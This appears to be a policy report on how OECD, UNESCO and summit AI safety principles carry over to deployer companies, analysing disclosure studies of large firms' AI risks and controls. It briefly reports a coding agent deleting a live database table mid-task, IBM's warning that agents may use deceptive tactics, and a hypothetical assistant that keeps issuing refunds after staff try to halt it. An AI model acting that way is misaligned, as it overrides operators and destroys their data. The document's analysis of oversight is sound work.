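# Which AI safety commitments survive when global principles reach downstream companies

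## What global AI principles ask of companies

Global AI principles are non-binding statements in which governments, working through international bodies, set out how organisations should build and use artificial intelligence. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first such standard between governments, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019 and revised it in 2023 and May 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, and the G7 governments later added a code of conduct for organisations that build advanced AI. Governments negotiate these texts, but only companies can carry out much of what they recommend, and most companies that offer AI to the public did not build it.

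### Who builds and who uses

A bank that wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions about their accounts might buy access to a large language model, write instructions for it, connect it to the account records and put the bank's logo on the chat window. The company that trained the model is the developer, which the EU AI Act calls a provider. The bank is the deployer, meaning a company that uses an AI system in its own work or in what it offers customers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a non-frontier company is any company that does not train one. The bank is still non-frontier if its data scientists train a small model to spot card fraud, though it is both the developer and the deployer of that model.

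The developer decides what data the model learns from, which requests it should refuse and which tests it must pass before release. A bank that uses the model for an assistant can't change any of that, but it does decide whether the assistant may only read balances or also move money, which conversations staff review, who holds the access keys, and who can take the assistant offline outside business hours.

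Four safety concerns recur in the international texts, and each has a concrete form at the bank:

- Human oversight: a named person can understand, check, override or stop an AI system. Here, someone in customer operations reads the assistant's answers and can correct them.
- Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. An assistant with payment rights that goes on issuing refunds after staff have tried to halt it would be a small case.
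- Misuse: someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster gets the assistant to draft convincing messages in the bank's name.
- AI security: protection of AI systems, their data and their access rights against attack or theft. A stolen key that opens the account records is a security failure even if the model behaves perfectly.

### The clauses and their addressees

A bank has dropped a commitment only if someone asked it to make one. The OECD recommends that governments promote and implement its principles, and calls on "all AI actors" to do the same "according to their respective roles". It defines AI actors to include "organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI", so the bank is one of them. UNESCO addresses its Recommendation first to member states, but also offers "ethical guidance to all AI actors", including business enterprises. Individual clauses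 are less clear about whom they address.

| Concern | OECD, 2024 wording | Addressee | UNESCO, 2021 wording | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | "capacity for human agency and oversight" (1.2b) | AI actors | "final human determination" for irreversible or life-and-death decisions (para. 26) | None named |
| Loss of control | Systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" (1.4b) | None named | "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans" (para. 36) | None named |
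| Misuse | Safeguards against "intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse" (1.2b) | AI actors | "investigate, prevent and mitigate any potentially malicious uses" (para. 55) | Member states, with researchers |
| AI security | No "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" (1.4a) | None named | Avoid and eliminate "vulnerabilities to attack" (para. 27) | None named |

The OECD's clause on overriding systems is the newest of these. The 2019 version of its principle on robustness, security and safety had no provision for stopping a system that had gone wrong. In an April 2024 report to its Council, the OECD (2024) proposed one, citing "discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems" at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Ministers adopted the change on 3 May 2024.

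The adopted wording is milder than its source. It omits the report's phrase about losing control and applies to systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", which covers a rude chatbot as well as a system that resists correction. The words "by human interaction" appear in the OECD's background note but not in the clause, so an automatic cut-off would seem to satisfy it. The clause also doesn't specify who must provide the mechanisms. They "should be in place, as appropriate", and a bank that read only this sentence could conclude that the developer must supply them. That reading is hard to sustain because clause 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting all the principles "based on their roles". Only the bank can disconnect its assistant from its own payment system, so the bank must provide that part of the override.

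The OECD's 2024 revision made companies more directly responsible for guarding against misuse. In 2019, the OECD expected systems to function appropriately under "foreseeable use or misuse". The revision added that AI actors should implement safeguards against misuse, including human oversight. As the OECD's report uses the term, misuse can be intentional, as with cyber-attacks and disinformation, or unintentional, as a result of human error or technical failure.

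UNESCO places more of the responsibility on governments. It asks member states to fight malicious use and to ensure that responsibility for an AI system can always be traced to a person or legal entity. Its ten principles contain nothing on overriding or shutting down a running system. UNESCO does ask companies directly to develop "due diligence and oversight mechanisms" and to monitor AI systems through every phase of their life. Its most concrete demand, which appears under transparency, is that people whose rights a decision affects should be able to take their case to "a designated staff member" who can "review and correct the decision". A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could use that demand almost as written to define an employee's role.

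Qualifiers soften almost all of this. The OECD asks for risk management according to each actor's role, context and "ability to act", and a deployer can argue that it has little ability to act on a model it did not train. That argument has some force for the model's internal behaviour but very little for permissions, staffing and the off switch. The same clause mentions co-operation with suppliers, so a bank that cannot inspect the model still has reason to ask its developer for information.

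### Bletchley and Seoul: demands on frontier developers

The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which prompted the OECD's override clause, also produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it, according to the Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). The declaration places "a particularly strong responsibility" on those developing frontier AI, to be met through safety testing and evaluations. The stated purpose is "to prevent misuse and issues of control".

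This text partly covers deployers, since the governments encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open about their plans. But those plans are for measuring, monitoring and mitigating "potentially harmful capabilities", and a bank that buys access to a model is poorly placed to measure whether that model could help someone build a weapon. Attendance at the summit's testing session also suggests that deployers were not the main audience. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's publication of the chair's statement on the session, lists the industry participants as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, with no bank, insurer or hospital among them.

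Half a year later, around the follow-up summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024). They agreed to define thresholds at which a frontier model's severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These commitments are for companies that train and release such models, which banks do not do.

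These governments did not ask banks to test for dangerous capabilities, so a bank's AI policy that omits such tests has not dropped a global commitment. The OECD has asked for the ability to switch off AI systems since May 2024, so a later policy that doesn't settle who can switch off the customer assistant has dropped one. A company writing its policy in 2021 could have taken oversight, security and a less detailed notion of misuse from the OECD, but there was no override clause at that time.

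The division is weak because it treats loss of control as a property of the model, for its developer to test and contain, when part of the problem arises at the deployer. A bank that gives an assistant authority to move money increases the harm a failure could cause, however well the developer tested the model. The 2024 OECD clause covers this situation, but the Seoul commitments do so only through what a developer chooses to let its customers do.

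### Two counts of the source texts

Two studies from 2026 surveyed the content of international and national texts, which limits what companies could have taken from them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 documents that supranational bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team then ran a topic-modelling program, which groups sentences of similar meaning, on all 13 documents and merged the two sets of results into 157 concepts. Eight of the 13 documents come from EU bodies, so the vocabulary leans towards the EU's.

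The team lists human oversight as a key concept of the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention, which are both legal instruments, but not of the OECD or UNESCO texts. Those two texts do contain oversight clauses, so the difference is probably in emphasis.

Golpayegani and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act clarifies responsibilities along the supply chain but leaves gaps in holding some actors to account, and they name data providers and model developers. This is the study's most important finding for deployers such as the bank, because those actors are its suppliers. If the assistant misleads customers because of something in the model's training, the bank has to answer to them but may have little influence over the company that could fix the cause. The study reads the OECD text too narrowly when it describes it as addressed to governments and not to individual persons, because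 the text also calls on all AI actors.

*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) is broader but less detailed, covering 54 declarations, 45 of them national and nine from international actors. A single researcher recorded which principles appeared in each declaration's own list. Fairness, privacy and societal well-being appeared in more than half the declarations in each of the four regions studied. Security did so in three regions, and autonomy in only one.

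The study reports no share for misuse or loss of control, and the nearest figures come from older reviews it cites. Fjeld and colleagues found human control of technology in 69% of 36 documents, while Corrêa and colleagues found that three of 200 guidelines (1.5%) dealt with long-term AI risks. Long-term risk is a broader category than loss of control, and the guidelines predate the 2024 texts. Even so, the large gap between the two figures suggests that loss of control was already rare in the principles themselves.

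The exact percentages in *Ethics Without Teeth?* deserve some caution. The abstract puts accountability at 100%, but the body of the paper puts it at 75%. The method section gives a total of 54 texts, but the appendix lists 42. The regional percentages are mostly rounded eighths (13%, 38%, 63%, 88%), which fits the eight or nine documents per region in the appendix better than the 54 in the method section.

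Its more useful classification sorts texts by enforceability. Declarative texts list values with no law, oversight body or reporting duty behind them. Procedural texts add tools such as impact assessments but have no legal force, and institutionalised texts come with regulators and fines. Most of the 54 declarations are declarative. UNESCO's and the OECD's impact assessment tools are procedural, and the EU AI Act is institutionalised. A company that ignores an OECD clause therefore faces no penalty under the clause itself.

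### Mention, promise and working control

A company's documents can address a concern at three levels. The weakest is a mention, which only names the concern. In a promise, the company says it will do something about the concern. In a working control, the company says who does what and when, and gives evidence that they do it.

Suppose the bank prints this sentence in its annual report: "Our customer assistant operates under human oversight." That is a mention. It sounds like more, because it is in the present tense and describes a practice, but it commits the bank to no act that a reader could later check. If the bank wrote "We will have staff review the assistant's answers and correct mistakes", it would be making a promise. For a working control the sentence has to grow considerably. The head of customer operations reviews flagged conversations every working day and has authority to switch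 the assistant off; last year the team reviewed 3,100 conversations, corrected 140 answers and suspended the assistant twice; internal audit checked the log. (The figures are invented, but a real report would need figures of that kind.)

Distinguishing between the first two levels takes judgement, and careful readers will sometimes classify the same sentence differently. Working controls are easier to recognise because readers only need to check whether the text includes a named role, a timetable and a record.

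By this measure, the global texts score low. The OECD asks for mechanisms but doesn't specify who should operate them or how often they should be tested. UNESCO's provision for a designated staff member is about as specific as either text gets. A company that copied the OECD principles into its own policy would have promises, but the role, the timetable and the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, whether from its own risk managers, a regulator or a contract with a supplier.

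### What a public document can prove

Company documents are the only evidence that exists for thousands of firms at once, but they can overstate or understate what a company does. The familiar worry is overstatement. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for companies that display an ethical commitment with little substance behind it, but even a sincere policy can change little in daily work. *Ethics Without Teeth?* describes an audit of Twitter by Yee and colleagues, who found that the company's automated moderation wrongly flagged posts from marginalised communities more often than other posts, although Twitter had published commitments to fairness. The same review summarises research on how organisations adopt AI principles, which found that penalties applied only to malicious violations and that honest breaches often went unaddressed.

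Companies may also have controls that their public documents don't mention. A bank has good reason not to publish how it protects its access keys or what would trigger a shutdown, because attackers could use that information. It may keep a good stop procedure in a general manual on operational risk that never uses the term AI, and a researcher searching for AI policies would miss it. Small firms often publish nothing. The absence of a control from public documents is therefore weak evidence that the company lacks it, and weakest for security controls, which companies have reason to keep confidential.

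The three levels differ in how far they can be trusted. A mention takes one sentence, and a company can add it because its competitors did or because investors asked. A rise in mentions from one year to the next may therefore reflect only a change in reporting habits. A working control is harder to fake because it specifies a role, a date and a number in writing, and an auditor, a regulator or a former employee can compare each of them with what happened.

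## Risks acknowledged by 200 of the largest companies

Mentions are the easiest of the three levels to count across many companies, because a reader only has to find the sentence. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted them in the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They call these mentions acknowledgements, which they define as public statements in which a company recognises that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response.

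### How the researchers counted

The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, selected the 100 largest companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 at random from ranks 101 to 1,000. The top 100 include Nvidia, Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, and the random sample includes Hilton, Volkswagen and Tata Steel. Of the 200 companies, 89 are headquartered in the United States and 26 in China. The researchers classed 186 as deployers.

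They collected 539 documents: an annual report from every company, plus sustainability reports, AI principles, policies and investor material. A language model triaged the 13,999 search results, and a person then accepted or rejected them. They left out product manuals, rules for employees that a company had not deliberately published, and model cards (technical descriptions of individual AI models). In June 2026 they invited the companies to correct the record. Their emails reached 173 companies, and 16 responded.

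A program then extracted 7,085 passages surrounding matches for 165 search terms, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled each passage with whichever of 24 risks it acknowledged. To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The model's agreement with the human coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human coders agreed with one another less, at 0.43 to 0.72, which suggests that the judgement is open to interpretation. A human reviewer with access to the original documents made the final decision on every risk for every company.

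The list of 24 risks is the taxonomy that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues published in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). Its current version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. It matches the four concerns in the global principles imperfectly:

- Misuse falls mainly under "weapons and cyberattacks" and "fraud and scams".
- AI security has an entry of its own.
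- Loss of control has none, and its parts lie in "AI misalignment" (systems acting against the goals of their designers or users), "dangerous capabilities" (abilities such as cyber-offence or self-copying that could enable mass harm) and "multi-agent risks" (harm from several AI systems interacting).
- Human oversight is a safeguard and not a risk, so it has no entry either. The nearest are "loss of human agency", which covers handing key decisions to AI, and "overreliance and unsafe use".

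A company that promised human review of every AI decision but named no danger would therefore score nothing.

### How many companies name any risk

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). They counted each of the top 100 once and gave a weight of nine to each of the 100 companies drawn at random from the other 900. These weights imply that about 65 of the 100 randomly drawn companies acknowledged no risk, about twice as many as in the top 100.

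Timing does not explain the silence, since about three-quarters of the documents date from 2025 or 2026, well after the OECD adopted its clause on overriding AI systems in May 2024. Some of it may be due to language, because the website searches used English keywords and the final collection contains only seven Chinese-language documents. The 26 Chinese companies may have said more than the collection shows.

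Five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements. Discrimination was the most common, acknowledged by 41 of the top 100 companies, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy and the devaluation of human creativity. The sample quotations on human creativity, from Disney, Apple and Qualcomm, are about copyright and the ownership of AI-generated work rather than broader cultural concerns.

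### The other 87

Thirteen of the top 100 train their own general-purpose models: Alphabet, Alibaba, Amazon, AMD, Apple, China Mobile, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, Samsung and Tencent. They acknowledge 8.1 risks each on average, while the other 87 acknowledge only 2.1. The published tables give percentages for the 13 and for all 100, so the figure for the 87 comes from subtraction.

| Risk | Top 100 | Top 1,000, estimate (95% interval) | Of 13 general-purpose developers | Of the other 87 |
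|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (for comparison) | 41% | 18.5% (12.4–24.6) | 11 | 30 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% (10.3–21.9) | 8 | 27 |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 11.0% (6.2–15.8) | 6 | 23 |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 2.4% (1.5–6.4) | 9 | 6 |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% (0.4–3.1) | 2 | 2 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% (0.4–3.1) | 4 | 0 |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0.2% (0.2–2.9) | 2 | 0 |
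| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% (0.1–2.8) | 1 | 0 |

Outside the 13 developers, about a third of the other 87 companies still mention discrimination. Far fewer mention AI security: only six of the 87 acknowledge that attackers could exploit weaknesses in their AI systems, compared with nine of the 13 developers. Some developers mention dangerous capabilities, misalignment or multi-agent risks, but none of the other 187 companies in the full sample does, including those drawn at random.

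In the bottom rows, the lower end of each interval is the number of companies the researchers found. The upper end allows for companies the sample missed, since finding none in a sample of 100 is still compatible with about 3% of the 900 companies it represents, or about 27 companies. A few mid-sized companies may well discuss misalignment somewhere, but it can't be common.

The 13 general-purpose developers in the sample only partly overlap with frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing because the sample covers only publicly traded companies. Some of the 13, such as Salesforce and China Mobile, build general-purpose models but are not known for the most capable ones. The distinction matters for misalignment, which only Alphabet and IBM acknowledge. IBM's guidance on AI agents warns that they may apply learned goals inappropriately in new situations or use "deceptive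 tactics". IBM is also the only company in the sample that mentions multi-agent risks. Although IBM trains and sells models, it seems better classed as non-frontier, which would make it the only non-frontier company among the 200 to acknowledge misalignment.

Alphabet's acknowledgement is less detailed. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google named the risk of systems acting adversarially towards people but did not set out a response, writing only that protection against it "may require additional Framework components".

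### Misuse of whose AI?

Twenty-seven of the 87 companies acknowledge risks from weapons and cyberattacks, nearly as many as acknowledge discrimination. This suggests that concern about misuse has survived quite well outside the developers, but the sample quotations in *Unmitigated?* point to a different conclusion.

Google and Microsoft, for example, write about how their own models could help an attacker. Google describes a model "capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks", and Microsoft describes one that gives significant help to someone attacking critical infrastructure. T-Mobile US and PepsiCo write about attacks on themselves. T-Mobile expects criminals to use AI to get around its security controls and hide the evidence, and PepsiCo warns that generative AI could help criminals create new malware.

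In the fraud examples, National Bank of Canada, Blackstone, Coinbase, Applied Materials and JPMorgan Chase all describe criminals who use AI to fake identities, imitate staff or write better phishing emails. Blackstone, an investment firm, adds that impersonators have in some cases gained access to confidential data. None of the five passages mentions that someone might misuse an AI system the company itself offers.

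These seven quotations come from companies that don't train general-purpose models, and all seven concern outsiders using their own AI against the company. The researchers chose them as illustrations, so they cannot establish a proportion. Under the OECD's clause, however, AI actors should have safeguards against misuse of AI systems, including the ones they run. For a bank with a customer assistant, that includes the risk that a fraudster uses the assistant to deceive its customers. A warning to shareholders that criminals now write better emails does not address that risk. The 27 and the 23 are therefore better read as upper limits on how often the misuse concern survives.

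Neighbouring categories contain exceptions. The software company SAP, which is not among the 13, forbids developing, using or selling AI for surveillance that targets people in disregard of their human rights. That rule addresses misuse of the company's own products, and it prohibits the misuse rather than just mentioning it. The researchers coded it under disinformation and surveillance, a risk that 12 of the top 100 acknowledge.

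The few non-developers are more specific about AI security. Mastercard describes data poisoning, in which attackers feed a model misleading data so that it learns the wrong thing. GE Vernova, which makes power-generation equipment, requires its suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoned data and hidden backdoors. Of the non-developers' quotations, this one comes closest to describing a working control, because an auditor could ask a supplier for the catalogue. However, the duty falls on the supplier, and it is unclear from the quotation how GE Vernova checks compliance.

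A company can disclose a risk without revealing its defences. Saeri and colleagues make this point with American cybersecurity rules, under which public companies must publicly describe how they manage cyber risk, while operators of critical infrastructure report details confidentially. Similarly, a company can say that attackers might manipulate its AI systems without telling them how. Secrecy is therefore a weak explanation for why 81 of the 87 do not mention AI security vulnerabilities.

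### Oversight and control under plainer names

The zero for misalignment may be partly due to vocabulary. One expert in the companion survey described a coding agent that deleted a table in a company's live database while carrying out a larger task, and classed this as an AI pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one. The company's risk managers would more likely record it as an IT failure, which the taxonomy places under "capability and robustness", meaning systems that do not perform reliably. Eighteen of the top 100 companies acknowledge that risk, including 12 that are not among the 13 developers.

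The American bank PNC, which was included through the random draw, warns that automated systems may suffer outages and that people are sometimes better than highly automated tools at noticing anomalous data. This is close to the "undesired behaviour" in the OECD's override clause, and it gives a reason for keeping people involved. But the quoted passage describes a system that does its job badly, not one that keeps running after staff have tried to stop it, which is the part of loss of control that an off switch is meant to address.

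Even fewer companies acknowledge risks related to human oversight. Two of the 87 acknowledge loss of human agency, including the software company Palantir, which argues that AI works best when it assists human decisions and does not replace them. Palantir, SAP and L'Oréal are the only three that acknowledge overreliance. SAP discusses users becoming emotionally attached to AI systems. Palantir criticises oversight as companies often practise it, pointing out that people who supervise autonomous vehicles can make an emergency worse because nobody stays ready to intervene after a long stretch of doing nothing.

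L'Oréal comes closest to the global principles. In its code of ethics, the company promises not to "over rely on algorithmic decision-making without safeguards and human oversight". That sentence alone doesn't specify who provides the oversight or for which decisions.

These low numbers measure how many companies acknowledge a risk, not how many promise human oversight. Such promises would mostly fall among what Saeri and colleagues call mitigations, actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of an AI risk. They found at least one mitigation at 71 of the top 100 companies and estimate that 38.6% of the top 1,000 have at least one. Only 68 of the top 100 acknowledge any risk, so at least three describe a mitigation without acknowledging a risk.

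The researchers searched for phrases such as "human oversight", "human review" and "human-in-the-loop", but they do not report how many companies used them when describing a mitigation. Human coders agreed only weakly on which type of mitigation a passage described, with agreement scores of 0.24 to 0.42. The team worked from a draft list of types that later changed substantially, and companies seldom gave enough detail to connect a mitigation with a risk. The 71 could therefore include a bank with a tested shutdown procedure and another that only mentions training its staff in responsible AI.

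### Comparison with expert ratings

To judge whether companies mention the right risks, the team used a ranking from a companion survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The team recruited 272 AI risk experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

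Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. To rate severity, each expert divided 100% probability among five levels of harm by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", covered harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments added no new AI safeguards, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, both fell to about 12%.

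These probabilities may well be too high. The experts were not trained forecasters, some had put themselves forward, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. A general tendency to overestimate would matter less when comparing risks.

**Severity.** Companies do not mention severe risks more often than mild ones. Across 23 risks, the rank correlation between expected severity and acknowledgement was −0.16, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. For example, the experts gave discrimination a 39.4% chance of severe or catastrophic harm and misalignment a 39.3% chance, but 41 of the top 100 companies acknowledge discrimination and two acknowledge misalignment.

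However, severity is a harsh standard for judging a deployer's annual report, because the experts rated harm to the world and an annual report mainly covers harm to the company. A supermarket chain, for example, has no obvious reason to tell its investors about models that copy themselves. The experts' ratings of who is exposed to each risk, and who should deal with it, are fairer tests.

Companies mention a risk more often when experts consider their sector vulnerable to it. For each step up the five-point vulnerability scale, the chance that a company mentioned the risk was 7.4 percentage points higher (interval 4.0 to 10.8). Some of this association may come from the information sector, which experts rated extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk and whose companies also mention nearly all of them. Even where experts rated a sector extremely vulnerable, companies did not mention the risk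 in 77% of cases.

The experts rated the financial sector extremely vulnerable to all seven risks closest to the global principles, but financial companies acknowledge these risks selectively. Of the 21 financial companies in the top 100, 11 acknowledge AI-enabled fraud, nine acknowledge cyberattacks and two acknowledge weaknesses in AI systems themselves. None acknowledges loss of human agency, dangerous capabilities, misalignment or multi-agent risks.

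The experts also scored, from 1 to 5, how responsible each kind of company is for addressing each risk. The score combines who ought to lead, who has the skills and who contributes to the harm.

| Risk | Responsibility of general-purpose developers | Responsibility of deployers | Deployers in the top 100 that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 4.7 | 4.7 | 1% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 4.7 | 4.3 | 16% |
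| Loss of human agency | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 4.8 | 4.1 | 34% |
| Fraud and scams | 4.5 | 4.1 | 28% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4% |
| AI misalignment | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2% |

Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between responsibility for a risk and acknowledgement of it. This result is weak for deployers, because their responsibility scores for all 23 risks lie between 3.7 and 4.7, which leaves little variation to detect. The levels are more informative, since deployers hardly mention multi-agent risks or loss of human agency, although the experts gave them as much responsibility as developers for the first and almost as much for the second. The last column overstates how often ordinary deployers acknowledge risks, because 12 of the 13 general-purpose developers also deploy AI and are counted among its 96 companies. The 1% represents a single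 deployer, IBM.

The Delphi study's high scores for deployers are in tension with another of its conclusions, that for the most severe harms, action by deployers and users "would come too late or operate at too small a scale". Saeri and colleagues inferred this themselves, and they acknowledge that they never asked the experts which mitigations work. The conclusion is plausible for a model that helps someone design a weapon, since a bank's controls on its own assistant don't affect people who access the same model elsewhere.

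For more ordinary risks, some of the experts' written comments place responsibility on deployers instead. One expert argued that security weaknesses lie in the complete AI system, not the model, so whoever deploys the system has to manage them. Another, drawing on experience at a deployer, called deployers primarily responsible for privacy because they choose the supplier, decide how long to keep records of conversations and control who has access. A bank could likewise be called primarily responsible for its assistant's permissions and off switch.

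Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both studies. According to the researchers, the bank reviewed the designs but did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. The bank deploys AI, and deployers benefit from a finding that developers and governments carry the main responsibility. However, the company study does not present banks favorably. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind both studies, also receives money from some of the companies in the sample. The researchers state that this funding had no influence either.

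### A three-tier reporting scheme

Saeri and colleagues propose that large companies report on AI risks in three tiers. Every large company would cover a small common core of risks, such as AI-enabled cyber threats. Each would then add the risks its sector is vulnerable to, followed by the risks its role makes it responsible for. A large bank that deploys AI would report on cyber threats because of its size, on fraud because it is in finance, and on multi-agent risks because it is a deployer.

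The model for disclosing AI risks is climate reporting, where companies began with scattered voluntary statements and later moved to common formats and legal duties. *Unmitigated?* cites research by Downar and colleagues, who found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the United Kingdom required them to publish the figures. The parallel is limited because an acknowledged risk is a written statement, with no quantity that readers can compare from year to year as they can with emissions.

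The role tier would change the most. Nearly all companies in the sample would have to report multi-agent risks, up from one, and deployers would have to consider how their AI agents interact with those of suppliers or customers. The cyber and fraud items would change less because many financial companies already report them, though the quotations suggest that they do so as potential victims. As written, the scheme would let a bank meet both requirements by describing criminals' use of AI, without mentioning misuse of its own assistant. Splitting each category into attacks on the company and misuse of the company's systems would close that gap.

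The researchers also recommend that companies state which safeguard addresses which risk. This would address the concerns in the global principles better than a longer list of risks would. For example, a bank that listed "an assistant that issues payments it should not" would have to list its safeguard beside that risk, and readers could see whether the entry named anyone with the authority to switch the assistant off.

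## Controls disclosed by 2,972 companies

Saeri and colleagues estimated that most large companies have not written even one sentence acknowledging a risk. A larger dataset, from a voluntary survey called the AI Company Data Initiative, records what companies say they have set up, such as board committees, oversight policies and inventories of models. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, launched the survey in 2024 and built it with UNESCO, based on UNESCO's Recommendation. Fowler (2026), the Foundation's director of responsible business, said the survey was needed because of "a striking lack of data" on how companies use AI, as opposed to how they develop it.

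*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, reports the first results, which cover 2,972 companies. Few companies anywhere train frontier models, so the totals are almost entirely for non-frontier companies.

### Selection and coding

The Foundation scored each sector by the risks AI poses to its workers and to human rights, and gave riskier sectors more places in its non-random sample. Within each sector, it favoured companies with a high market value and many employees. It then adjusted the list so that about 60% came from developed markets and most of the rest from emerging ones. Investors could nominate further companies, which replaced lower-ranked ones.

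Of the 2,972 companies, 1,279 are in Asia, 676 in Europe outside the United Kingdom, 600 in North America, 150 in Latin America, 126 in the United Kingdom, 93 in Australasia and 48 in Africa. They span 11 sectors, from real estate with 191 companies to industrials and information technology with 355 each. Energy, materials and real estate, which the Foundation found to lag on many measures, account for 807 of the companies, and finance accounts for 192. A different mix of sectors would have produced different totals, so the percentages describe only these companies.

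A language model filled in most of the survey from public documents such as annual and sustainability reports, governance web pages, and privacy and cybersecurity policies. It could enter an answer only where a document stated the fact explicitly. Passages that needed interpretation went into a separate notes field and did not count. Analysts reviewed the model's output while developing the prompts and later spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. The Foundation also invited companies to correct and extend their entries, but it thanks only 14 for actively sharing their practices.

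The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO do not publish an error rate from the spot checks, whereas Saeri and colleagues measured how often their model agreed with human readers. The Foundation and UNESCO also do not explain how their model handled documents in languages other than English, which matters because 43% of the companies are in Asia.

The strict coding rule makes undercounting likely. Suppose a bank writes that "experienced colleagues supervise our digital channels". A reader might reasonably take this to include the AI assistant on the bank's website, but the rule wouldn't count it as an oversight policy because the sentence doesn't mention AI. The published figures also combine companies that say they lack a control with companies that say nothing about it. A low percentage therefore shows only that few companies document the control publicly.

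### From the board to the machine

| Arrangement | Share of companies | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,299 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,189 |
| Dedicated team or resource for AI governance | 31% | 921 |
| Ability to trace a system's ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% | 458 |
| Policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 369 |
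| Formal registry of AI models | 2.7% | 80 |
| AI safety and security taskforce | 2.5% | at most 74 |

Fewer companies disclose arrangements that are closer to the running system. This is probably partly because listed companies routinely describe their board committees but have little reason to describe an internal inventory. But a human-oversight policy is easy to publish, reveals nothing useful to attackers and appeals to customers, so secrecy is a poor explanation for its absence at seven companies in eight.

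The highest figures in the table also need some discounting. A strategy may be purely commercial, and a board committee can have AI in its terms of reference without spending much time on it. The Foundation cites a 2024 Deloitte survey in which 14% of boards regularly discussed AI. Deloitte surveyed different companies, and did so earlier, but the gap between 14% and 40% suggests that some of the board oversight in the dataset is nominal.

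A policy that a human oversees AI systems commits a company to oversight but does not show that it happens. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO recommend that companies specify review points, the thresholds that trigger a review, and who can "pause, override, or roll back a system", which together come close to a working control. They do not count how many of the 369 policies contain such details. If most resemble the general statements that the Foundation criticises elsewhere in its findings, far fewer than 369 document a working control.

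Training also affects oversight, because people can't check a system they don't understand. About 31% of the companies offer staff some AI training, but only 12% offer structured training across the organisation. Employees also need a way to report problems, and 2.3% of the companies disclose one for complaints about AI.

A model registry is an inventory of the AI models a company runs. Staff who want to stop a faulty model first have to know where it is in use. Financial companies make up 31% of those with a registry, and information technology companies 21%. That is about 25 financial companies, or 13% of the financial companies in the dataset, and about 17 technology companies, or 5% of the technology companies. Finance may lead because banks have long kept inventories of the statistical models they use for lending and trading.

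**Impact assessments.** The dataset includes 836 companies that report some kind of AI impact assessment, a study of the harm a system might do. Of these, 28.7%, or about 240, also report a human-oversight policy. In total, 369 companies report such a policy, which leaves about 129 among the 2,136 companies that report no assessment, or 6%. Companies that report an assessment are thus nearly five times as likely to publish an oversight policy. The Foundation treats the 28.7% as a shortfall because the other 71.3% have looked for possible harms without disclosing who would step in.

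The link between assessments and oversight may not be causal, since a company with a long sustainability report has more chances to mention both. The assessments are also mostly about personal data. Of all the companies, 18% report a data protection assessment and 14.5% a privacy assessment, compared with 7% for human rights and 5% for ethics. The survey question has no separate category for assessing whether a system could be attacked, misused or hard to stop.

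### Differences by region, sector and size

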